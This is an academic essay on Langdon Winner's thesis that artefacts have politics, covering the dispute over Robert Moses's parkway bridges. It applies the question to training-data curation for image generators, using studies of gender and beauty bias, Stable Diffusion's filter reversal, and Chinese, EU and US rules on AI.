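The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that the design takes the place of an open political decision. Suppose a town council votes to ban lorries from a street and then puts up a low barrier. The barrier satisfies the first three premises, since another barrier was possible, this one keeps lorries out, and it is set in concrete. But the vote settled the issue, and the barrier only enforces the result.

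### The dispute over the bridges

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Joerges (1999) traced the bridge story to two interviews in Caro's book. In one, Shapiro said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who measured one of the bridges decades after Moses built them. Koppelman found that it was eleven feet high at the kerb, and only inferred from the height that Moses had meant to keep buses out.

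Caro's notes list no source for the order except Shapiro, according to Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, which quotes a 2021 *Washington Post* fact check. Shapiro gave Caro 100 hours of interviews on condition that Caro not use them while Shapiro was alive, and died two years before the book came out. Shapiro was in a position to know about the order, but other historians couldn't question him. The historian Kenneth Jackson told the *Post* that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had attributed their height to cost.

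Joerges also argues that the bridges had no buses to stop, because American parkways were meant for pleasure driving and their rules already excluded trucks and buses. Joerges found one exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus operators won permission after a long debate. Long Island also had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads, so people without cars had other routes to the coast.

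Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, had doubted the story too, but changed his mind in 2017. History News Network's *Fact Check* reports that he compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, and found those on the Southern State substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives an average clearance of 107.6 inches for the eastbound side, with four bridges under eight feet. The Saw Mill Parkway, north of the city, had the highest clearance Campanella cited.

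| | Height in inches |
|---|---|
| Southern State Parkway, average clearance eastbound | 107.6 |
| Saw Mill Parkway, clearance | 123.2 |
| A bus today, according to the historian Peter Shulman | about 118 |
| A bus in Winner's account | 144 |

These measurements count against Joerges's statement that Moses did nothing different from other park commissioners. They don't establish his motive, since a builder trying to save money might also build lower. Shulman adds that a bus needs some room to spare, so even the Saw Mill's bridges would probably be too low for a modern one. If buses in the 1920s were twelve feet tall, they wouldn't have fit under either set of bridges, and the extra foot or so that Moses took off would have excluded no additional buses.

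Buses did reach Jones Beach. A library catalogue lists a timetable from the North Shore Bus Co., *Jones Beach State Park* (1937), for buses from Flushing, in Queens, and four places on Long Island. This refutes the version of the story in which no bus could get to the beach. Caro's claim was that buses had to take local roads, which made the trip long and tiring. The catalogue entry doesn't include the journey time or any information about who made the trip.

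An opinion piece in City Journal also objects that less than 5% of New York's residents were Black in 1930, so most of the people whom low bridges kept out would have been white and working-class. This weakens the story as an example of racial exclusion more than of class exclusion, and Winner had mentioned both. It doesn't rule out a racist motive, because Moses could have wanted to exclude a small group.

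The evidence supports the claim that the bridges were unusually low, but it leaves Moses's reasons uncertain and suggests that the height made little practical difference while the ban on buses lasted. The ban is the bigger problem for Winner's argument, because it means a rule already kept buses out, whatever the height of the bridges.

Even so, the bridges may have made the rule harder to undo. If bus passengers on Long Island had won the same argument as the bus operators at Mount Vernon, the buses still wouldn't have fitted until someone paid to rebuild the bridges. This is a smaller claim than Winner's, but it doesn't depend on what Moses intended.

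### Whether the power is in the thing

Joerges's wider objection is that all artefacts get their power from their "authorization", meaning the accepted rules about who may use them and for what, rather than from their shape. Joerges borrows the idea from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's view of words. For example, "I sentence you to five years" sends someone to prison only if a judge says it in court.

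Much of what people know about Jones Beach fits this view, since permits and fares can keep people out even where the bridges are high. According to Caro, buses needed permits to enter the state parks, and Black groups found these permits very hard to get. In 1951 Moses reported that the 80-cent fare was keeping low-income families away and sending them to crowded Coney Island.

But Joerges goes too far in saying that a building's form constrains people only rarely and in trivial ways. A wheelchair user may have every right to enter a library and still be unable to get up the steps. People in authority can decide whether to build a ramp, but until there is one, the steps keep the wheelchair user out. A design can also hinder the same person on one day and not another, as Bruno Latour pointed out in a remark Joerges quotes about automatic door closers, which discriminate against furniture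 removers and anyone else with full hands.

The social effects of a design can change even when the design doesn't, which complicates the third premise. Cheap second-hand cars were available to American workers by the 1920s, and as more families bought them, a ban on buses or a low bridge excluded fewer people.

### Whether an artefact has one meaning

Pinch and Bijker (1984) developed another line of criticism in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, using the bicycle as one of their examples. They wanted sociologists to study technology as some already studied science, by explaining accepted and rejected ideas in the same way instead of assuming that an idea's truth explains its acceptance. "Interpretative flexibility" means that different social groups can understand the same thing differently. "Closure" is the process by which the groups stop disagreeing, so that one understanding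 comes to seem obvious.

Whether McCormick's machines worked depends on whose problem they were supposed to solve. They were a failure for an engineer who wanted sound castings but worked for an owner who wanted to get rid of the union, so their design alone can't explain why the company bought them.

Interpretative flexibility supports the first premise of Winner's argument, because a design that now looks inevitable may once have had serious rivals. But it also suggests that people, rather than the design alone, settled the question by coming to agree on what the thing was for, and that they could start disagreeing again.

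Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, took this further in a reply to Joerges. They thought it a mistake to ask whether Winner or Joerges had the true story of the bridges, because anyone who asks this assumes that someone can finally establish what Moses intended. They called the story a kind of urban legend for academics and held that all artefacts are essentially ambivalent. Joerges (1999) quotes them in *Scams Cannot be Busted* as saying that "technology does and does not have politics".

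Joerges answered that urban legends have no known author and almost never have documents behind them, whereas the bridge story has both. He also pointed out that people dealing with a practical problem often need one reasonably clear version of the facts. According to a message on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, some scholars took Woolgar and Cooper's article as an evasion and others as a useful reminder of how rarely historians find conclusive proof.

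Woolgar and Cooper's argument is stronger on motives than on effects. Historians may never agree on why Moses built low, because the main witness is dead and the other evidence fits several explanations. But a bus 118 inches tall won't pass under a bridge with 107 inches of clearance, and people can agree on that whether they see the bridge as a barrier, a way to save money or part of a landscape. NYC Urbanism describes a bus full of high-school students that hit a bridge on the Southern State Parkway.

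### What remains without the bridges

If the bridge story is false, Winner loses his most vivid example of someone deliberately designing a structure to exclude people. Joerges calls it the only immediately plausible such case in the essay, but McCormick's machines seem at least as good an example. Winner quotes McCormick's wish to "weed out the bad element among the men", and the machines' poor results make it hard to believe that the company kept them for the castings they made. However, this is a single case, and Winner relies on one historian for it.

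Disputes over what designers intended hardly affect the part of Winner's argument that doesn't depend on intentions. Steps exclude wheelchair users whatever the architect had in mind, and a $50,000 harvester favours large farms even if its inventors preferred small ones. In both cases, critics could identify who gained and who lost without knowing the designers' motives. Winner told Joerges that his point "is not explanatory, it is about political choices".

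It is a mistake to infer a design's purpose from its effects, or to assume that it settled an issue because it is physically solid. Anyone who says that a design settled an issue has to show that another design was available, that it would have affected people differently, and that no rule, price or custom had already produced the same result.

### Designs that keep changing

Most of Winner's examples are solid objects that stay the same for years. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, argue that this stability is what allowed Moses's bridges to have politics in Winner's sense. They draw on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who compared the world of man-made things to a table, which both connects and separates the people sitting around it. On this view, a bridge that stops buses also becomes part of the shared world that people take for granted, and because it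 stays put, they can point to it and argue about it. In 2017, for example, Campanella could still measure bridges that Moses had built some 90 years earlier.

Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that the algorithms that select posts on social media differ from Winner's bridges because they keep adjusting to what users do. TikTok's main page changes with each person's behaviour, so two users never see quite the same page to argue about. They conclude that scholars can't simply apply Winner's account of bridges to such systems, though some have done so with face recognition and news feeds.

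Longo and Coeckelbergh are right that the third premise fits these systems badly, but some things can stay fixed in a system that is constantly adjusted. If a company changes its ranking every hour, always to keep people watching, its aim stays the same, and users have no more say in that aim than bus passengers had in the height of a bridge. Longo and Coeckelbergh accept that platforms also have durable parts, such as their moderation policies. For a system that keeps changing, the third premise has to be about whichever part stays the same and who can change it.

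Whether choosing an image model's training data can settle a social question depends on what other data the developer could have used, whom the choice affects, and how easily someone else can undo it.

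## How far curation decisions fix social outcomes

Suppose a filter removes many photographs of female engineers from a training set. This could affect how many women become engineers only if the generator then drew fewer female engineers and people saw its pictures instead of more balanced ones. The pictures would also have to change people's beliefs, and those beliefs would have to change whom companies hire or what girls choose to study. The effect can shrink at every step. Even a large effect would have little lasting influence on social outcomes if the developer could easily reverse it and did.

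### From the dataset to the pictures people see

Good evidence shows that curation changes what a model draws. OpenAI's filters made its test model draw fewer women as CEOs, and Brack and colleagues raised the share of men by eight percentage points just by using different captions. But the data don't fully determine the output. In the *No Safe Dose* experiment, most unsafe outputs remained after the filter removed every flagged training picture.

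Finished models often show a skewed version of the world. *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* (2024) examined 1,000 pictures from five platforms. Men made up 93% of the physicians in the pictures, compared with 62% of real American physicians, and one platform's pictures included no women.

Image generators can also skew toward attractive faces. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, collected 51,300 faces from 27 generators, using prompts that never mentioned attractiveness. American adults then rated the attractiveness of a sample of these faces, mixed with photographs of real people, from 1 to 7. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, the generated faces scored 0.34 to 2.06 points higher than the photographs. Aesthetic filtering of the training data is one plausible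 cause, but Alvero and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of later tuning.

Users decide which generated pictures other people see. A designer who asks for "a doctor" and gets four men can pass on the skew by using the first picture, or cancel it out by asking for a woman. Audits of what models produce don't record which pictures users kept.

The effect of a skewed generator also depends on what people would have seen without it. In August 2020, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 kinds of people, such as "neighbour" and "lawyer", for *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024). For the 685 occupations they could match to official American statistics, men made up on average about 57.5% of the people pictured and about 54% of the real workers. A later study by the same lead researcher, described in Scimex's *AI picks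 up gender and age stereotypes found online*, found that online images also show women as younger than men. A generated picture of a male lawyer may therefore replace a stock photograph of a male lawyer, which changes very little.

### Whether skewed pictures change beliefs

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 423 American adults. One group looked up occupations on Google Images and uploaded a picture of each, another looked them up on Google News and uploaded a text for each, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants then rated the gender they associated with each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

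The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of the other two groups. If we read the ratings as shares, that is like moving from 60% men to 63%. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

The experiment compared pictures with text, so it can't show what a more balanced set of pictures would have done. People also gave their ratings soon after uploading the pictures, so their ratings may partly reflect what they had just seen. Three days later, the image group still showed more bias than the control group on a test of reaction times, but Guilbeault and colleagues treat the test's results as only suggestive.

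Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans what looked like image search results for four little-known occupations, such as "peruker", an old word for a wig-maker. Each participant saw nine men for every woman in some occupations and equal numbers in others. Before seeing any pictures, participants tended to assume that these workers were men. Afterwards, 58% thought a woman was more likely to do the job when they had seen equal numbers, compared with 31% when they had seen mostly men.

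The participants also chose between a man and a woman for each job. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after seeing equal numbers of men and women than after seeing mostly men (roughly 64% versus 39%, inferred from the reported test statistics). In a later version of the experiment, pictures with seven women for every three men shifted people's assumptions towards women. In the first experiment, the mostly male pictures hardly changed people's initial assumptions. A male-dominated dataset may therefore maintain an existing assumption more than it creates a new one.

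These effects are large, but the study's design made large effects more likely. Someone who knows nothing about perukers can reasonably learn from the pictures, having little else to go on. People know much more about nurses and engineers. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study in which image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by only about 7%. The hiring choice was also hypothetical, with nobody's wages or reputation at stake.

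Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly saw six photographs, of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the generated headshots, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the headshots and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

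Such brief exposure is realistic for someone scrolling through a phone. But the control group saw no people, so the result doesn't show how much a generator trained on different data would have helped. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test how long the change lasts.

Generated faces can also affect how people judge real applicants. In another part of their study, Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw eight profiles with generated faces, and others saw the same written profiles with ordinary photographs. Both groups also assessed the same twelve candidates with real faces, mixed in with the eight. Participants who had seen the generated faces advanced 72.5% of those twelve to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect.

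The study deliberately used very attractive generated faces, with an average rating of 5.75. The generator with the most attractive faces in the audit averaged about 5.2, so ordinary output would probably have a smaller effect. The generated faces also looked more polished and had a different demographic mix, and either difference might explain part of the result.

### From beliefs to institutions

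These experiments measure ratings or hypothetical decisions, not whether the membership of a company, school or profession changes over time. Real employers also read references, hold interviews and have to consider discrimination laws, all of which could weaken a picture's influence, though repeated exposure over years could strengthen it.

Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, and did the same for 52 countries three months later. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more men in the results. Inequality and the images could reinforce each other, but the simplest explanation is that unequal societies produce and publish more pictures of men, so changing the pictures wouldn't necessarily change the society.

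A rough calculation shows how the effect of a change in a dataset can shrink before it reaches hiring decisions. The captions in Brack and colleagues' experiment changed the share of men by 8 percentage points. When Vlasceanu and Amodio changed the share from 90% to 50%, hiring choices moved by about 25 points. If the effect is proportional, a change of 8 points would move choices by about 5 points. If only a fifth of the pictures people see of a job come from this generator, choices would move by about 1 point.

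The proportions are guesses, and the hiring figure comes from unfamiliar jobs. Still, a shift of one percentage point would change the outcome of 1,000 out of 100,000 hiring decisions between a man and a woman. That is a good reason for developers to care about the mix of people in their data, but an effect of that size falls far short of determining who becomes an engineer.

### A filter that lasted two weeks

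A curation choice settles an issue in Winner's sense only if it is also hard to reverse. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022, is a good test because the company published its thresholds.

The company had filtered the training data with LAION's NSFW classifier, allowing a maximum score of 0.1. According to Fortune (2022), its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic ones, because a model that could make both was too dangerous. Some users called the filtering censorship. The Decoder quotes a moderator of an online community who argued that nobody stops artists from drawing anything they want with a brush.

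Users also complained that the model could no longer imitate particular artists or draw celebrities well. Mostaque said this came from a change in how the model processed text, not from the filter. People who object to a real change may therefore blame the wrong decision for it.

Version 2.1 followed on 7 December. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the old filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate. The company says it made the filter less aggressive in response to user feedback, while still removing adult content. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the filter's new limit as 0.98.

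Under the earlier threshold formula, the first limit implies that keeping a bad picture is nine times as bad as losing a good one, and the second implies that losing a good picture is 49 times as bad as keeping a bad one. The company's values probably didn't change that much in two weeks. More likely, the classifier's scores weren't accurate probabilities, and many harmless pictures of people scored well above 0.1. If so, the reversal partly corrected a technical mistake, and even people who wanted a strict filter could have welcomed some of it.

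The company changed its decision about training data without training a new model from scratch. The smaller version of 2.0 had taken 1.4 million training steps, and the company trained it for another 220,000, or about 16% as many.

### Why some choices last longer

Loosening a filter, as Stability AI did, is easier than tightening one, because it is hard to remove what a model has already learned. OpenAI gave this reason when it filtered DALL·E 2's data. A company also can't recall copies of a model it has released for download, so people who had earlier versions of Stable Diffusion on their computers could keep using them whatever filter Stability AI chose for 2.0.

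Other developers can also keep using a curation choice after its makers have turned to other work. Taylor and colleagues describe researchers using LAION's pictures with aesthetic scores of at least 6.5 to test training methods and build new datasets. One team that studied attacks on image generators defined the beauty of a model's output as the share of its pictures that met this threshold. A new method whose pictures score higher on the old predictor will then look like an improvement. LAION's early CLIP filter also still affects MONET and other recent datasets, which start from image-text pairs that passed it.

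Developers often reuse existing datasets and filters out of habit, but they don't have to. Baidu built its own aesthetic scorer, and MOSS-Image dropped a filter after testing it. Both had the money and staff to do so. A small university group is more likely to download a ready-made dataset and accept the choices in it.

A tendency in generated images can also persist when companies retrain their models. Alvero and colleagues compared successive versions of Midjourney and of OpenAI's image model. By automated measures, the faces became less unusually attractive with each release, but human ratings didn't show the same decline. Raters had scored OpenAI's faces 2.06 points more attractive than photographs, and that gap fell only to 1.81, while Midjourney's rose from 0.97 to 1.62 over three versions. The companies may not have tried to change this, so the figures don't prove that they couldn't.

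### Who can reverse a choice

Stability AI could loosen its filter within weeks because it had the model, access to the training images and a cluster of 256 processors. Because the company had released the model openly, other people with enough skill and computing power could also retrain it, as Mostaque pointed out to critics. Most users have neither, so they can only complain or, in some cases, use versions that others make.

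Customers of a closed service have fewer options. They can write longer prompts, but they can't retrain the model, and they usually don't know which filters affected it. Switching to a competitor helps only if competitors have made different choices. A customer who wants ordinary-looking faces would have found that all 23 generators in the human ratings leaned the same way.

Some of the people affected don't use the models. In the hiring experiment, an applicant might have lost an interview because the person judging them had just seen a series of generated faces. In real life, that applicant wouldn't know the faces existed and would have no reason to complain to the company that made them. A girl can also be harmed by a model she has never used if her classmates use it to make a fake nude of her.

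How easily people can complain to a company affects which choices it reverses. The people who complained about Stable Diffusion 2.0 wanted to make more kinds of pictures, and they could reach the company easily. People whom a looser filter might harm were less likely to take part in the discussion. A quick response to users therefore shows that a company can reverse a choice, but not that everyone affected had a say.

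### When governments decide

Curation settles an issue in Winner's sense only if it replaces an open political decision. Governments have begun making some of these decisions themselves, but their rules apply at different points.

| Rule | Training data | Outputs | Government purchasing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures and 2025 standards | Yes | Yes | No | In force |
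| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Not directly | Yes | No | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| US order on "woke AI" and its guidance | Only as information that agencies may request | Yes, for language models that agencies buy | Yes | In force, but the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless extended |

China regulates training data most extensively. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", use data from lawful sources, and take steps against discrimination when selecting training data. Three national standards on generative AI took effect on 1 November 2025, including one on data for pre-training and fine-tuning and one on labelling. The standards are formally voluntary, but they describe in detail what the authorities expect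 of companies.

Under a 2024 Chinese technical document that preceded one of these standards, developers were not to collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful. A developer following this rule would have to reject an archive of 100,000 news photographs if 6,000 were forbidden, losing the other 94,000 as well. The government has then made the trade-off between admitting forbidden images and losing acceptable ones, and the developer only carries it out. This is a political decision that Chinese citizens could not openly contest.

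Chinese rules might also affect image generators made elsewhere, because Microsoft and NVIDIA use Alibaba's Qwen models to describe or sort their training pictures. If a rule made those models describe photographs of protests vaguely, American training captions could become vague too. Comparing Qwen's captions for such photographs with those of other models would test this.

An amendment to the EU's AI Act prohibits AI apps that "undress" people in photographs, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It regulates what an app does and doesn't set a threshold for training pictures. To comply, a developer might filter the data more strictly, or might instead block certain prompts and check the results. Hardly anyone disagrees with what the ban prohibits, and developers still decide how many lawful nudes to keep in their training data.

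In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). As one reason for acting, the order cites a major model, apparently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in generated images. Yet its requirements cover only large language models that federal agencies buy, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

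The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, so critics can fairly say that its definition of neutrality is not neutral.

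The implementing guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the neutrality principle without that example and does not specify which pictures developers should include in training data. It requires agencies to ask sellers for basic documents, such as a summary of the model and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about training that affects accuracy and about changes made to satisfy another country's rules. For standalone image tools, agencies need only use the guidance, "where practicable", to decide which documents to request.

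Critics disagree about whether these rules demand too much or too little. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. Technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, objected to the "unbiased AI principles" or other parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

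GSA issued its AI acquisition policy on 1 October 2026 without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The new contract language took effect on 19 October (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon then issued its own guidance on AI procurements (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

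Purchasing rules could still influence products that everyone uses, because a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers. But the two principles wouldn't determine how that model should depict most people. It's fairly clear what historical accuracy requires for Vikings. For "a CEO", a developer could defend showing women in 31% of images as truthful or in 50% as neutral, and the order doesn't specify which to use.
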